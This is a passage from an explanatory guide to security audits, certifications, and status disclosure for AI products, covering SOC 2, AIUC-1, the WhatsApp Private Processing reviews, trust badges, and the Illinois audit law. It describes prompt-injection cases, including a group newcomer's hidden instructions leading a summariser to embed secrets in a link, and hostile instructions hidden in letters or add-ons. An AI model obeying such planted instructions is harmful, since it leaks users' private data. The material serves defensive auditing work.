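
SOC 2 reports give reasonable assurance and come in two types. A Type I report covers whether the company had suitably designed controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually of three months to a year. If the clinic company switched on its log on 30 June, it could get a clean Type I report for that date before anyone knew whether the log would keep running, and only a Type II examination could find the nine-day gap.

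A Type II report lists the auditor's tests and their results. The auditor can judge some test failures immaterial and still give an unqualified opinion, so clinics should read the results as well as the opinion. They should also look for controls that the company expects its customers to run. For example, if the company relies on each clinic to close the accounts of staff who leave, the opinion doesn't cover the gap left by a clinic that forgets.

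A clean SOC 2 report gives almost no information about how well a model resists attack. Suppose one of a company's controls is to attack its own model every quarter and review the results. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the attacks and held the review. Even if half the attacks succeeded, the control worked as designed as long as staff followed the procedure for handling successful attacks.

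The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is revising its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported the start of the consultation in October. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, so reports issued this winter still use the old criteria. According to CertPro, a compliance vendor, the AICPA also planned to start expanding its oversight of SOC 2 peer reviews, in which accountants check each other's work, in June 2026. Better peer review may help more than better criteria, because Delve's auditors are accused of approving reports without doing real checks.

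### Adding technical tests: AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced an offering that addresses the gap in SOC 2. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes technical tests. The partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai, whose firm sells this kind of assurance, calls the offering promising and says it includes quarterly retesting.

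Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced in May that it had received an AIUC-1 certificate. It says certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, and that the standard draws on the OWASP list for language models and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. For the clinic assistant, the SOC 2 examination could cover logins and logs, and the AIUC-1 tests could include a referral letter with hidden instructions.

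Little is known about the results so far. The public evidence is mostly announcements, such as Fieldguide's and one from the finance software company BlackLine, reported in November in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). These show that companies can get the certificate. Finding out whether certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks would require comparing them with uncertified ones. A buyer should ask how many of the scenarios succeeded, how many successes the standard allows, and whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product. Even with quarterly tests, customers could use an untested version of the hosted model for nearly three months.

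AIUC has mixed incentives because, according to Schellman, it offers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. It has a reason to be strict if it must pay claims on unsafe agents, but easier certification could bring in more customers. A clinic should therefore ask whether AIUC insures the product, and against what.

### Two reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp's Private Processing is a good example because two security firms reviewed it and both reports are public. The feature lets an AI model summarise a user's messages. WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but a model can't summarise text it can't read. Meta therefore runs the model inside secure enclaves. Before a phone sends messages, it checks an attestation, a signed statement from the enclave's chip that includes a digital fingerprint of the software inside. The phone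 compares that fingerprint with one signed by an outside company, Cloudflare. Another company, Fastly, relays the traffic to hide the user's identity from Meta.

In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that no other system, including its own, can access messages during processing. It also promises that tampering will either stop the system or become publicly discoverable, and that outsiders can verify these guarantees. Trail of Bits and NCC Group used these promises as the criteria for their reviews. Both published detailed findings with Meta's replies, Trail of Bits in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) and NCC Group in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

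| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 person-weeks in February 2025, then five person-days checking repairs | 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 |
| Scope | Design, infrastructure and code, with Meta insiders among the attackers | Similar, plus the choice of model and its standing instructions |
| Main exclusions | Physical attacks, outside companies' software, full analysis of the open-source model software | Outside companies' services, software dependencies |
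| Findings | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
| Fully fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Not fully fixed | 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 1 not fixed, 4 "risk accepted" |

One of the high-severity findings shows how an enclave can pass its checks and still leak data. The system loaded some settings after the chip had taken the software's fingerprint. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that loaded extra code, such as code to copy every message to a secret server. The phone would still have seen a valid fingerprint. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings, with short values that can't contain dangerous characters.

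NCC Group also tested the model for prompt injection. WhatsApp lets people join a group without seeing its earlier messages. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that a newcomer could post hidden instructions telling the model to put a link in another member's summary, with secrets from the earlier conversation inside the web address. If that member clicked the link, the secrets would go to the attacker. Meta stopped summaries from showing clickable links, and NCC Group confirmed the fix on 22 April 2025. The model may still obey the newcomer, but the attack would now do much less damage. David C recommends this kind of design.

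### Why the severity ratings differ

NCC Group and Trail of Bits examined much the same system, but Trail of Bits rated eight findings high and NCC Group rated none high. Several weaknesses appear in both reports with different ratings.

| Weakness | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| The phone believes the chip's own claim about its security updates | High, resolved | Low, fixed |
| The phone accepts a valid chip that doesn't belong to Meta | High, partly resolved | Low, not fixed |
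| Settings load after the fingerprint | High, resolved | Low, fixed |
| Old software versions never expire | Informational, resolved | Medium, fixed |
| The length of a reply leaks information | Low, unresolved | Informational, "risk accepted" |

Much of the disagreement comes from the firms' rating scales. NCC Group combines the harm from an attack with its difficulty in a single rating, while Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately. Both firms thought the flaw involving security updates could do great harm but would be hard to exploit, so Trail of Bits rated it high severity and high difficulty, and NCC Group rated it low risk.

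The firms also judged some of the harms differently. NCC Group described the late-loading settings mainly as network addresses that someone could change unnoticed, and rated the impact low. Trail of Bits found a way to use the same gap to run malicious code. A severity rating depends partly on how good an attack the auditor thought of, so counting high-severity findings from different firms is a poor way to compare two products.

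Adding the two reports' counts is also a mistake. heise online's *Writing Help* gives a total of 49 vulnerabilities, but at least seven seem to appear in both reports, so there were probably no more than 42 separate vulnerabilities.

### What a WhatsApp user may conclude

A user may conclude that two outside teams with access to the source code found serious flaws before launch, and that Meta fixed most of them. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or kept them afterwards. These findings are much better evidence than Meta's promise alone.

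Two high-severity findings stayed partly open. Outsiders can't fully verify Meta's guarantees because they can't rebuild the enclave's software from public source code to confirm that it matches what Meta runs. The phone's trust in chips that Meta doesn't own is more worrying, because researchers have cheaply extracted the secret key from one AMD chip, and a thief with such a key could build a fake enclave that phones would accept. NCC Group notes that the thief would also have to compromise some of Meta's own servers, because another layer of encryption protects messages in transit. This helps explain the issue's low rating.

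NCC Group's conclusion about hardware attacks depends on this open finding. It judged such attacks infeasible as long as a public log lists the chips that Meta uses, but when it retested in April 2025, Meta was still only planning that log. Trail of Bits did no physical tests, even though its list of attackers included insiders with physical access. Neither review can therefore rule out an attack by a skilled insider with laboratory equipment.

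Both reviews are also more than a year old. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code they read may differ from the version at launch. The contents page of Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* lists web search, which neither team names in its scope. Search queries have to leave the enclave, so users who turn on web search should want a review that covers it.

### Faults to look for

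Summaries often make audit results sound better than the full report does. Trail of Bits begins its April 2026 article by saying it found several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, "all of which Meta has patched", but later reports that 16 issues were resolved, four were partly resolved and eight were unresolved. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reported that Meta had addressed every issue before release. CyberInsider had earlier run a headline saying that the system "passes" NCC Group's audit, although NCC Group gave no pass or fail.

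An auditor's summary can be wrong. The executive summary by Hess and colleagues lists finding 19, a flaw in how the system fingerprints private files, as resolved, but their appendix on repairs lists it as unresolved. This is probably a drafting error, since their table of totals matches the appendix. A reader with only ten minutes should therefore read the table of findings and their status.

Companies also call a finding "resolved" when nobody independent has checked the fix. After NCC Group's retest, Meta replied that it had begun publishing its list of chips and that this gave "sufficient protection". NCC Group left the status at "Not Fixed". Trail of Bits examined the change and judged the finding partly resolved, because the list doesn't prove that the chips are genuine and untampered with. Someone who read only Meta's reply would have thought the finding was fully resolved. Each status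 in a report should include the date of the retest and the name of whoever did it.

A company can also close a finding by accepting the risk. Meta did this with four of NCC Group's findings, including the leak from message lengths, where it considered the harm too small to justify a fix. If Meta counted accepted risks as closed, it could advertise that it had closed 20 of 21 findings, or 95%, when it had fixed only 16, or 76%. Accepting a small risk can be sensible, and Meta gave its reasons each time. But the risks were to its users' privacy, so users should be able to read those reasons. The clinic company should likewise tell clinics about any risk to patients it accepts.

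### How much to publish

WhatsApp's users can check all this because Meta allowed both firms to publish. Most SOC 2 reports are available only to customers and other approved readers, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A clinic that signs one can read the report, but its patients can't, and a researcher who spots a mistake may be unable to discuss it publicly. A company can instead publish a SOC 3 report, which gives the auditor's opinion. That is better than a badge, but it leaves out the detailed tests, including the list of failed tests that a careful reader most needs.

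The main argument for secrecy is that a detailed report can help attackers. If the clinic company published a working attack on connectors it had not yet repaired, criminals could use it the same day. Repairing the original product doesn't remove the danger, because other products may share the flaw. Trail of Bits expects other companies' enclaves to have flaws like WhatsApp's. Those companies can learn about the risk from a published report, but attackers can also use it to learn where to look.

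It still seems right for the company to publish most findings in full, but only after the repair reaches users. Attackers can often find a flaw without the report, and if the report stays secret, defenders and customers can't learn from it. Getting a repair to users can take much longer than writing it. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that a WhatsApp update can take up to three months to reach people's phones.

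For an open finding, the company can publish the severity, the possible harm and any precautions, but withhold the steps of the attack until a fixed date. NCC Group's report shows that small redactions can be enough, since it includes long extracts of Meta's code with some file locations removed. The auditor should state in the report whether the redactions change the conclusion, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack.

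Some material, such as a model's weights or standing instructions, will stay private for commercial reasons. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing such files with a third party, who could later prove exactly what was running if a dispute arose. Hess and colleagues suggest that when Meta can't release new enclave software promptly, it should hire an independent reviewer to examine the changes and publish the result. Both arrangements let someone outside the company check files that the public can't check directly.

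## Telling users the audit status and keeping it true

Most people who use the clinic assistant will never open the auditor's report. The company therefore needs a one-paragraph status statement that a nurse might read on the login screen, and a two-page version that a clinic manager might read when comparing suppliers. Writing them takes an afternoon, but keeping them true as the software changes takes much more work. A well-known web seal failed to do this.

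### The fields of an honest statement

A status statement needs ten fields. The table gives the clinic company's entry for each field and the mistake it prevents. The entries, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Field | The clinic company's entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Access gateway, including the support contractor's accounts; logging service | Thinking that the audit covered the whole assistant |
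| Version | Gateway 3.1; logging service 2.0 | Applying the result to software the auditor never saw |
| Auditor | Example Audit Ltd, for a fixed fee; it sells us nothing else | Mistaking a consultant's opinion for an independent one |
| Criteria | Only clinic staff and the support contractor can pass the gateway, and the log records every request that passes | Reading "passed" as "secure" |
| Dates | Period covered: January to June 2026. Report: 28 August 2026 | Taking an old result for a new one |
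| Result | The gateway met the claim. The log did not meet it on nine days in March | Missing a failure behind an overall pass |
| Open findings | One, high severity, partly resolved: a full disk can still stop the log, but an alarm now warns our staff. The auditor tested the alarm on 14 August | Assuming that the company has finished the repair |
| Exclusions | Hosted model, document store, connectors, and each clinic's patient record system | Relying on parts that nobody examined |
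| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier after any change on our published list | Relying on a result that has lapsed |
| Report | Full text on our status page, with one attack withheld until we repair the log | Having to take our word for all this |

The long form for buyers also explains the exclusions, because a buyer may be able to do something about them.

| Not audited | Testing so far | Why nobody audited it | What could go wrong |
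|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The supplier's own tests | The supplier refused access | Hidden instructions in a letter could change its answers |
| Document store | Its maker's own tests | We are about to change hosts | Someone might reach the letters without passing the gateway |
| Connectors 4.2 | Our team sent 300 forbidden requests in May 2026, and the connectors refused them all | The budget ran out | A new kind of request might change a record, or an action might not reach the log |
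| Patient record system | Ask your record system's supplier | We have no right to test it | It might accept a change that it should refuse |

A nurse needs something much shorter:

> From January to June 2026, an outside firm checked who can get into this assistant and whether it logs every request. The login system passed. The log stopped for nine days in March and could stop again. No independent party has checked the AI model, the store of letters or the links to patient records. You should check a summary against the patient's record before you act on it. This notice was correct on 5 December 2026. You can tap here for details.

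The short form leaves out "audited" and "certified" because a nurse has no reason to know what either word covers. It lists the audited and unaudited components in the same type size and includes one thing the nurse can do about the unaudited ones.

A company that publishes such a statement may lose a sale to a competitor that displays several badges and admits no gaps. Clinics can remove much of this disadvantage by asking every bidder to fill in the same ten fields, because the competitor then has to admit its own gaps or leave a field noticeably blank.

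### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar form for AI evaluations, a structured section that an auditor can add to an evaluation report. It covers six kinds of context: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditor must also justify the methods and state their assumptions and limitations. The design draws on 25 earlier papers and on interviews with ten specialists.

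The team also scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, rating each part of the card from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had examined, averaging 1.25, but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and on selection, payment and conflicts of interest (0.15). None stated its obsolescence criteria, the changes that would put its results out of date. Reporting varied even within one company, with average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

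These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluation. A report with no outside review would still get full marks for review if it disclosed this and explained why. A card also can't prove that its entries are true. Completing one takes time that many auditors don't have.

The clinic company should still use two of the checklist's questions, about what would make the result obsolete and when someone will repeat the work. Both are much easier to answer honestly before anyone wants to ship an update. The card describes the context of an evaluation, so the company would have to add the open findings and the status of each fix. The company would also need the short form, because the interviewees reported that even policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level.

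### What companies disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the newest broad count of disclosed outside testing. It covers what the developers of 30 prominent AI agents had made public by 31 December 2025. It reports no information about third-party testing for 23 of the agents and documented testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. The published counts do not account for the other four. For 25 of the 30, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

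According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, but developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them.

These figures are nearly a year old, and they count disclosures rather than tests. The researchers used public information and ran no experiments. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some of the 23 products may have passed outside tests that their makers never mentioned, but buyers have no way to know which.

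Companies disclose ordinary compliance much more readily. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001. Companies usually post these on a trust page, which collects security documents for customers. A good trust page saves a buyer weeks of emails, but the company chooses what to post and when to remove it. For its Breeze agents, for example, HubSpot named the firm that had done a penetration test but gave no method or results. A buyer should trace each badge on the page to the organisation that issued it and check its scope.

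### Registries, labels and badges

An outside organisation can run the status page instead, which makes it harder for a company to leave an expired certificate on display. Running the page doesn't mean the organisation tested anything.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a public registry called STAR. Companies can now list AI services as well as cloud services, at two levels. At Level 1, the company fills in a questionnaire about its controls, without a third-party audit, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. Level 2 requires the questionnaire and an outside audit based on ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2, according to its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*.

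A badge called "Valid-AI-ted" sits between these levels, and a company gets it when software gives its Level 1 answers a high enough score. The software may well catch a vague or missing answer, but it can assess only the company's answers. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reported that alliance members could submit as often as they liked, and that others could resubmit up to ten times for a $595 fee. A company that fails can improve its security or its wording before resubmitting, and the badge doesn't show which it changed.

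STAR for AI Level 2 began on 20 November 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The Alliance announced that Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the registry before then. A certificate in the registry is not the same as Level 2, so a buyer should read the entry rather than just check that the company is listed. Even a Level 2 entry may not mean that anyone tested the model by attacking it.

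Singapore has a four-level label for internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers. Levels 1 and 2 rest entirely on the maker's declaration, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025). An approved laboratory and the agency review the paperwork, but neither has to test the device. At Level 3 the laboratory scans the device's software for common errors, known vulnerabilities and malware, which takes about three to five working days. At Level 4 the laboratory also attacks the device. Finland accepts only Levels 3 and 4 as equivalent to its own label, because its label requires independent testing.

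The Cloud Security Alliance and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore share the initials CSA, so "CSA Level 2" could mean an outside audit of a cloud service or a manufacturer's own declaration about a camera. The Singapore agency's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for Medical Devices* describes a second four-level label, on which penetration testing begins at Level 3 instead of Level 4. A clinic that buys both cameras and medical devices would have to look up each scale.

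The Singapore label handles expiry well, though. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore includes the expiry date in the registration number printed on the label. According to the agency's question-and-answer page, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme*, a label lasts only while the maker provides security updates, up to three years. Buyers can check a public list of labelled products, and the agency can remove a label. It also warns buyers that attackers may still hack a labelled device.

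The "Independent security review" badge on Google Play, the Android app store, requires a test by an authorised laboratory. According to the App Defense Alliance's *AL2*, the laboratory examines the public version of the app, and the developer has 60 days to fix any problems. The laboratory then sends Google a validation report, after which the developer can switch on the badge. Google (2023) described the criteria as "minimum best practices" for mobile security and privacy.

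The badge appears in the "Data safety" section, where developers describe what data they collect and share, but the App Defense Alliance warns that the review may not check whether those descriptions are accurate. A user who sees "no data shared with third parties" next to a badge for an independent review could easily conclude that a laboratory had confirmed that claim.

Users can look up some details of the testing behind the badge. Google (2022) described a directory that gave each app's validation date, laboratory and test steps. The App Defense Alliance has since moved to the Linux Foundation and opened a new portal in May 2026 with 45 certified apps, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026). The alliance tells developers that the public summary of a test omits sensitive findings. It was still developing its AI assessment in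 May, so a badge on a chatbot app covers the app around the model but not the model itself.

Directories of add-ons, which give AI agents new tools or instructions, are harder to make trustworthy. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents in their index could use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. Some directories show the result of an automated security check beside each add-on. Such a check can catch known malware, but it may miss a plain English instruction telling the agent to forward a file. The add-on may also call a server whose owner can change it after the scan. A result of "no issues found" therefore applies only to one version on one date, and it is of little use to readers unless the directory also gives the version, the date and the name of the scanner.

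| Display | Who checks | Mistake a reader could easily make |
|---|---|---|
| Company trust page | Whoever issued each certificate | Thinking that a company certificate covers the AI product |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The company, sometimes with automated scoring | Taking the scoring badge for an audit |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | A certification body or an accountant | Assuming that someone attacked the model |
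| Singapore label for devices, Levels 1 and 2 | The maker, with a review of its paperwork | Assuming that a laboratory tested the device |
| Singapore label for devices, Levels 3 and 4 | An approved laboratory | Thinking that nobody can hack the device |
| Google Play badge | An authorised laboratory | Thinking that the laboratory checked the privacy claims beside it |
| Check in an add-on directory | Usually a scanner | Assuming that the add-on hasn't changed since |

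### How TRUSTe's seal misled users

A weak badge can do more harm than having no badge if the companies that most need to reassure users are the most eager to get it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on TRUSTe, then the best-known seal for website privacy. Companies paid up to $7,999 a year to TRUSTe, which relied mainly on their self-assessments.

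Edelman measured how sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million popular sites.

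| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

By Bayes' theorem, a seal should raise a user's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, appearing on about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183) but 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). For a user who knew nothing else about a site, seeing the seal should have more than doubled the odds that the site was untrustworthy.

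Edelman considered whether TRUSTe's members looked worse only because they ran complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways. The seal still predicted worse behaviour when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and when he controlled for popularity and type. The problem seems to have grown. Of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998, none was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with one in January 2006. Reputable early members had probably given the seal a good name that later applicants could benefit from.

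TRUSTe rarely revoked a seal. Edelman cites the company's own report of two revocations in ten years. Users had sent TRUSTe 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The study has limits. SiteAdvisor didn't test whether sites followed TRUSTe's own rules, which allowed a member to send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His evidence that stricter checks produce a better seal is weaker than his evidence against TRUSTe. A rival programme, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only 1% of its members (three sites out of 287) were untrustworthy, but the estimated benefit was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine was also slow, had issued only 631 certificates and eventually stopped taking applications.

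Five years later the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case alleging that TRUSTe had broken its promise to recertify every member annually. The FTC said TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe's chief executive replied that this was less than 10% of the reviews due, and that most of the clients concerned had two-year contracts and got a review every other year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC*. Even if that's right, users couldn't tell from the seal whether TRUSTe had reviewed a site last month or two years ago. Printing the date of the last review beside the seal would have exposed the missed reviews.

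TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March 2015, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or giving other companies the means to do so. The second ban addresses a separate FTC complaint that TRUSTe had given clients text describing it as a non-profit and did not make them correct it after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008. The clinic company could cause the same problem by giving clinics a paragraph about its audit to paste into their leaflets, so it should give them a link instead.

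### Keeping the statement true

The clinic company can avoid TRUSTe's failure by deciding in advance what ends the audit status and who announces it.

The status page should start with the version. It can show the version the auditor examined beside the version clinics are running, and the company's release software can update the second number automatically. If the two differ, the page should change from "current" to "changed since audit" without waiting for anyone to decide that the change matters.

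The company and the auditor then agree on a list of changes and how each would affect the audit's validity. The list must be based on the claim that the audit supports. For example, a new model would invalidate an audit of resistance to hostile letters, but it needn't affect an audit of who can log in.

| Change | Effect on the gateway and log audit | What else the company must update |
|---|---|---|
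| New model, or an update to the old one | None, if every request still passes the gateway | Withdraw test results for the old model |
| New tool or connector | Suspended until the auditor confirms that nobody can use it to get round the gateway | Add the tool to the unaudited list |
| New supplier or host | Suspended if the supplier gets accounts or handles logins | Name the supplier and what it can see |
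| New way to log in | Cancelled until a retest | The short form for nurses |
| Security fix to the gateway | "Changed since audit" until the auditor reviews the fix | The version number |
| New attack that works on version 3.1 | Suspended at once, although the software is the same | The open findings |

If every security fix cancelled the audit, the company would have a reason to delay fixes. The company should release each fix immediately, show the audit status as "changed since audit", and pay the auditor in advance to review small changes within a few days. The auditor might need only an hour to read a ten-line fix, but must be free to require a full retest.

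The risk from small changes also adds up. Suppose the company updates the gateway every month, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody notices. The chance that at least one update has introduced such a flaw is about 6% after three months and 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, after a year. A company can use this calculation to choose how often to retest, although it will have to guess the 2% unless it has kept a record of how often past updates broke something. Quarterly retests, as in AIUC-1, make sense for software that changes every month but would be wasteful for a gateway that changes once a year.

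When something does go wrong, the page needs separate words for separate events:

- "Expired" means that the date has passed and nobody has done a new audit.
- "Suspended" means that the auditor has a reason to doubt the conclusion and is looking into it.
- "Withdrawn" means that the conclusion no longer holds, or never did.

The auditor should make the last two decisions, because the company has an interest in postponing them. The contract can let the auditor publish the new status on its own website within, say, two working days, whether or not the company agrees. The company should email every clinic the same day with the reason and any precaution to take, since few people will revisit the status page unprompted. It should also leave old entries on the page, so that a clinic investigating a strange record from April can see what the status was then.

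None of this works with a picture of a badge, because the picture stays on a leaflet or a reseller's website long after the status has changed. Google argues this about printed labels on household devices, and wants "live" labels whose current status buyers can look up in a central place. Printed labels can still help if they send people there, for example with a code to scan. International guidance on device labels also covers validity, renewal and revocation, according to a summary in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity*. The clinic company's login screen can load the status from the auditor's website each morning, and show "status unknown" if it can't.

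### What attestation can prove

A live status page still depends on the company to report truthfully which version it runs. Google wants labels to be "attestable" as well. The clinic company could meet that demand for the gateway with the kind of cryptographic attestation that WhatsApp's Private Processing uses:

1. The auditor builds gateway 3.1 from the source code under review and records its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
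2. The company runs the gateway in a secure enclave, and the chip calculates the fingerprint of whatever software actually starts.
3. A clinic's computer sends the server a random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
5. The clinic's computer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, and compares the fingerprint with the one on the auditor's website.

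The random number prevents the company, or a thief, from replaying an old answer from the chip. If the fingerprints match, the clinic has good evidence that the audited version is running at that moment, and it no longer has to trust the company's release notes. Singapore's scheme provides part of this assurance. At Level 3, the maker must give the laboratory a fingerprint of every file it submits, which identifies what the laboratory tested. This doesn't prove that a buyer's camera contains the same files, whereas an attestation comes from the running machine.

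Attestation can also enforce a withdrawal. If the auditor removes version 3.1 from the list of accepted fingerprints, clinics' computers can refuse to connect to it. Someone has to maintain that list, because an old version with a known flaw will still produce a valid signature.

Attestation would have the same weak points here as in WhatsApp's system: settings that load after the measurement, theft of a chip's key, and software that outsiders can't rebuild to check its fingerprint. The clinic company also can't attest to software on somebody else's machines, so the supplier of the hosted model would have to provide that attestation. This supplier has already refused an audit.

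Even a perfect attestation proves only which software is running, and that software may be flawed. During the nine days in March when the log recorded nothing, an attestation would have confirmed every morning that version 2.0 of the logging service was running unmodified.

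## Reporting audit status to regulators

The clinic company publishes its audit status because clinics want to see it. Companies that train the largest models increasingly have to report theirs by law. From 2028, Illinois will require them to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York only require them to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, and the EU's code of practice asks them to explain why if no outsider tested a model.

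The clinic company trains no models, so the three state laws put no duties on it, but they may apply to its model supplier. The supplier refused to give the clinic company's auditor access, but if it is large enough, it will have to give an auditor access to its records and publish a version of the report, which the clinic company can then read.

### What the Illinois audit covers

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports in Capitol News Illinois. A developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state, so the strictest of the three laws will probably shape what it does everywhere.

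The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have audits. A start-up with an equally powerful model but little revenue does not need one.

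The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act. This section requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

Law firms' summaries make the audit sound broader than it is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also refers to compliance with the Act. But the duties to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and register with the state are in other sections, so a developer could miss the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident and still get a clean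 audit. The auditor might notice anyway, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but a clean report doesn't necessarily mean that the developer met the deadline.

Most ordinary security is also outside the audit. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Only one of the ten topics that a framework must address is specifically about cybersecurity, and it concerns protecting unreleased model weights. A hidden instruction that deletes one patient's allergy warning involves neither a catastrophic risk nor unreleased weights. A clinic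 should read an Illinois audit as evidence about how its supplier manages extreme risks, and ask separately about prompt injection.

### The auditor's independence and access

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. These rules cover ownership and fees, two of the ties a buyer should check, but they leave gaps in both. The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm and doesn't mention its employees, so a team member who owns shares in the developer may only have to disclose them. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, would keep that person off the team.

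The Act also lets an auditor sell the developer other services or take a job there the day after signing the report. The developer chooses its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial, and no one rechecks a sample of the auditor's work.

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects this to considerably reduce the number of eligible auditors, since financial auditors may know too little about AI, and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit or may lack the necessary independence. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, there is roughly a year and a half between the law's passage and the first audits to build that expertise. An accounting firm could qualify sooner by contracting specialists, as long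 as the specialists do the technical work.

The auditor gets access to all materials that the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted copies of everything the developer published under the Act. In return, the developer may forbid copying or note-taking, require the auditor to work on its premises and impose confidentiality. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding six months later. The contract should at least let the auditor store working papers in a locked room at the developer's office.

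The Act guarantees access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that reading test results is no substitute for rerunning some of the tests. The auditor will find that argument much easier to win before signing the contract than halfway through the audit.

### What the report must contain

The Act lists seven items for the audit report.

| Required item | What a reader should look for |
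|---|---|
| Whether the developer "substantially complied" | What the auditor means by "substantially", which the Act doesn't define |
| Material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations | Whether the developer has repaired each one, since the Act doesn't ask |
| A detailed assessment of internal controls | Whether the senior people responsible can actually stop a release |
| The people who carried out the audit | Whether any of them used to work for the developer |
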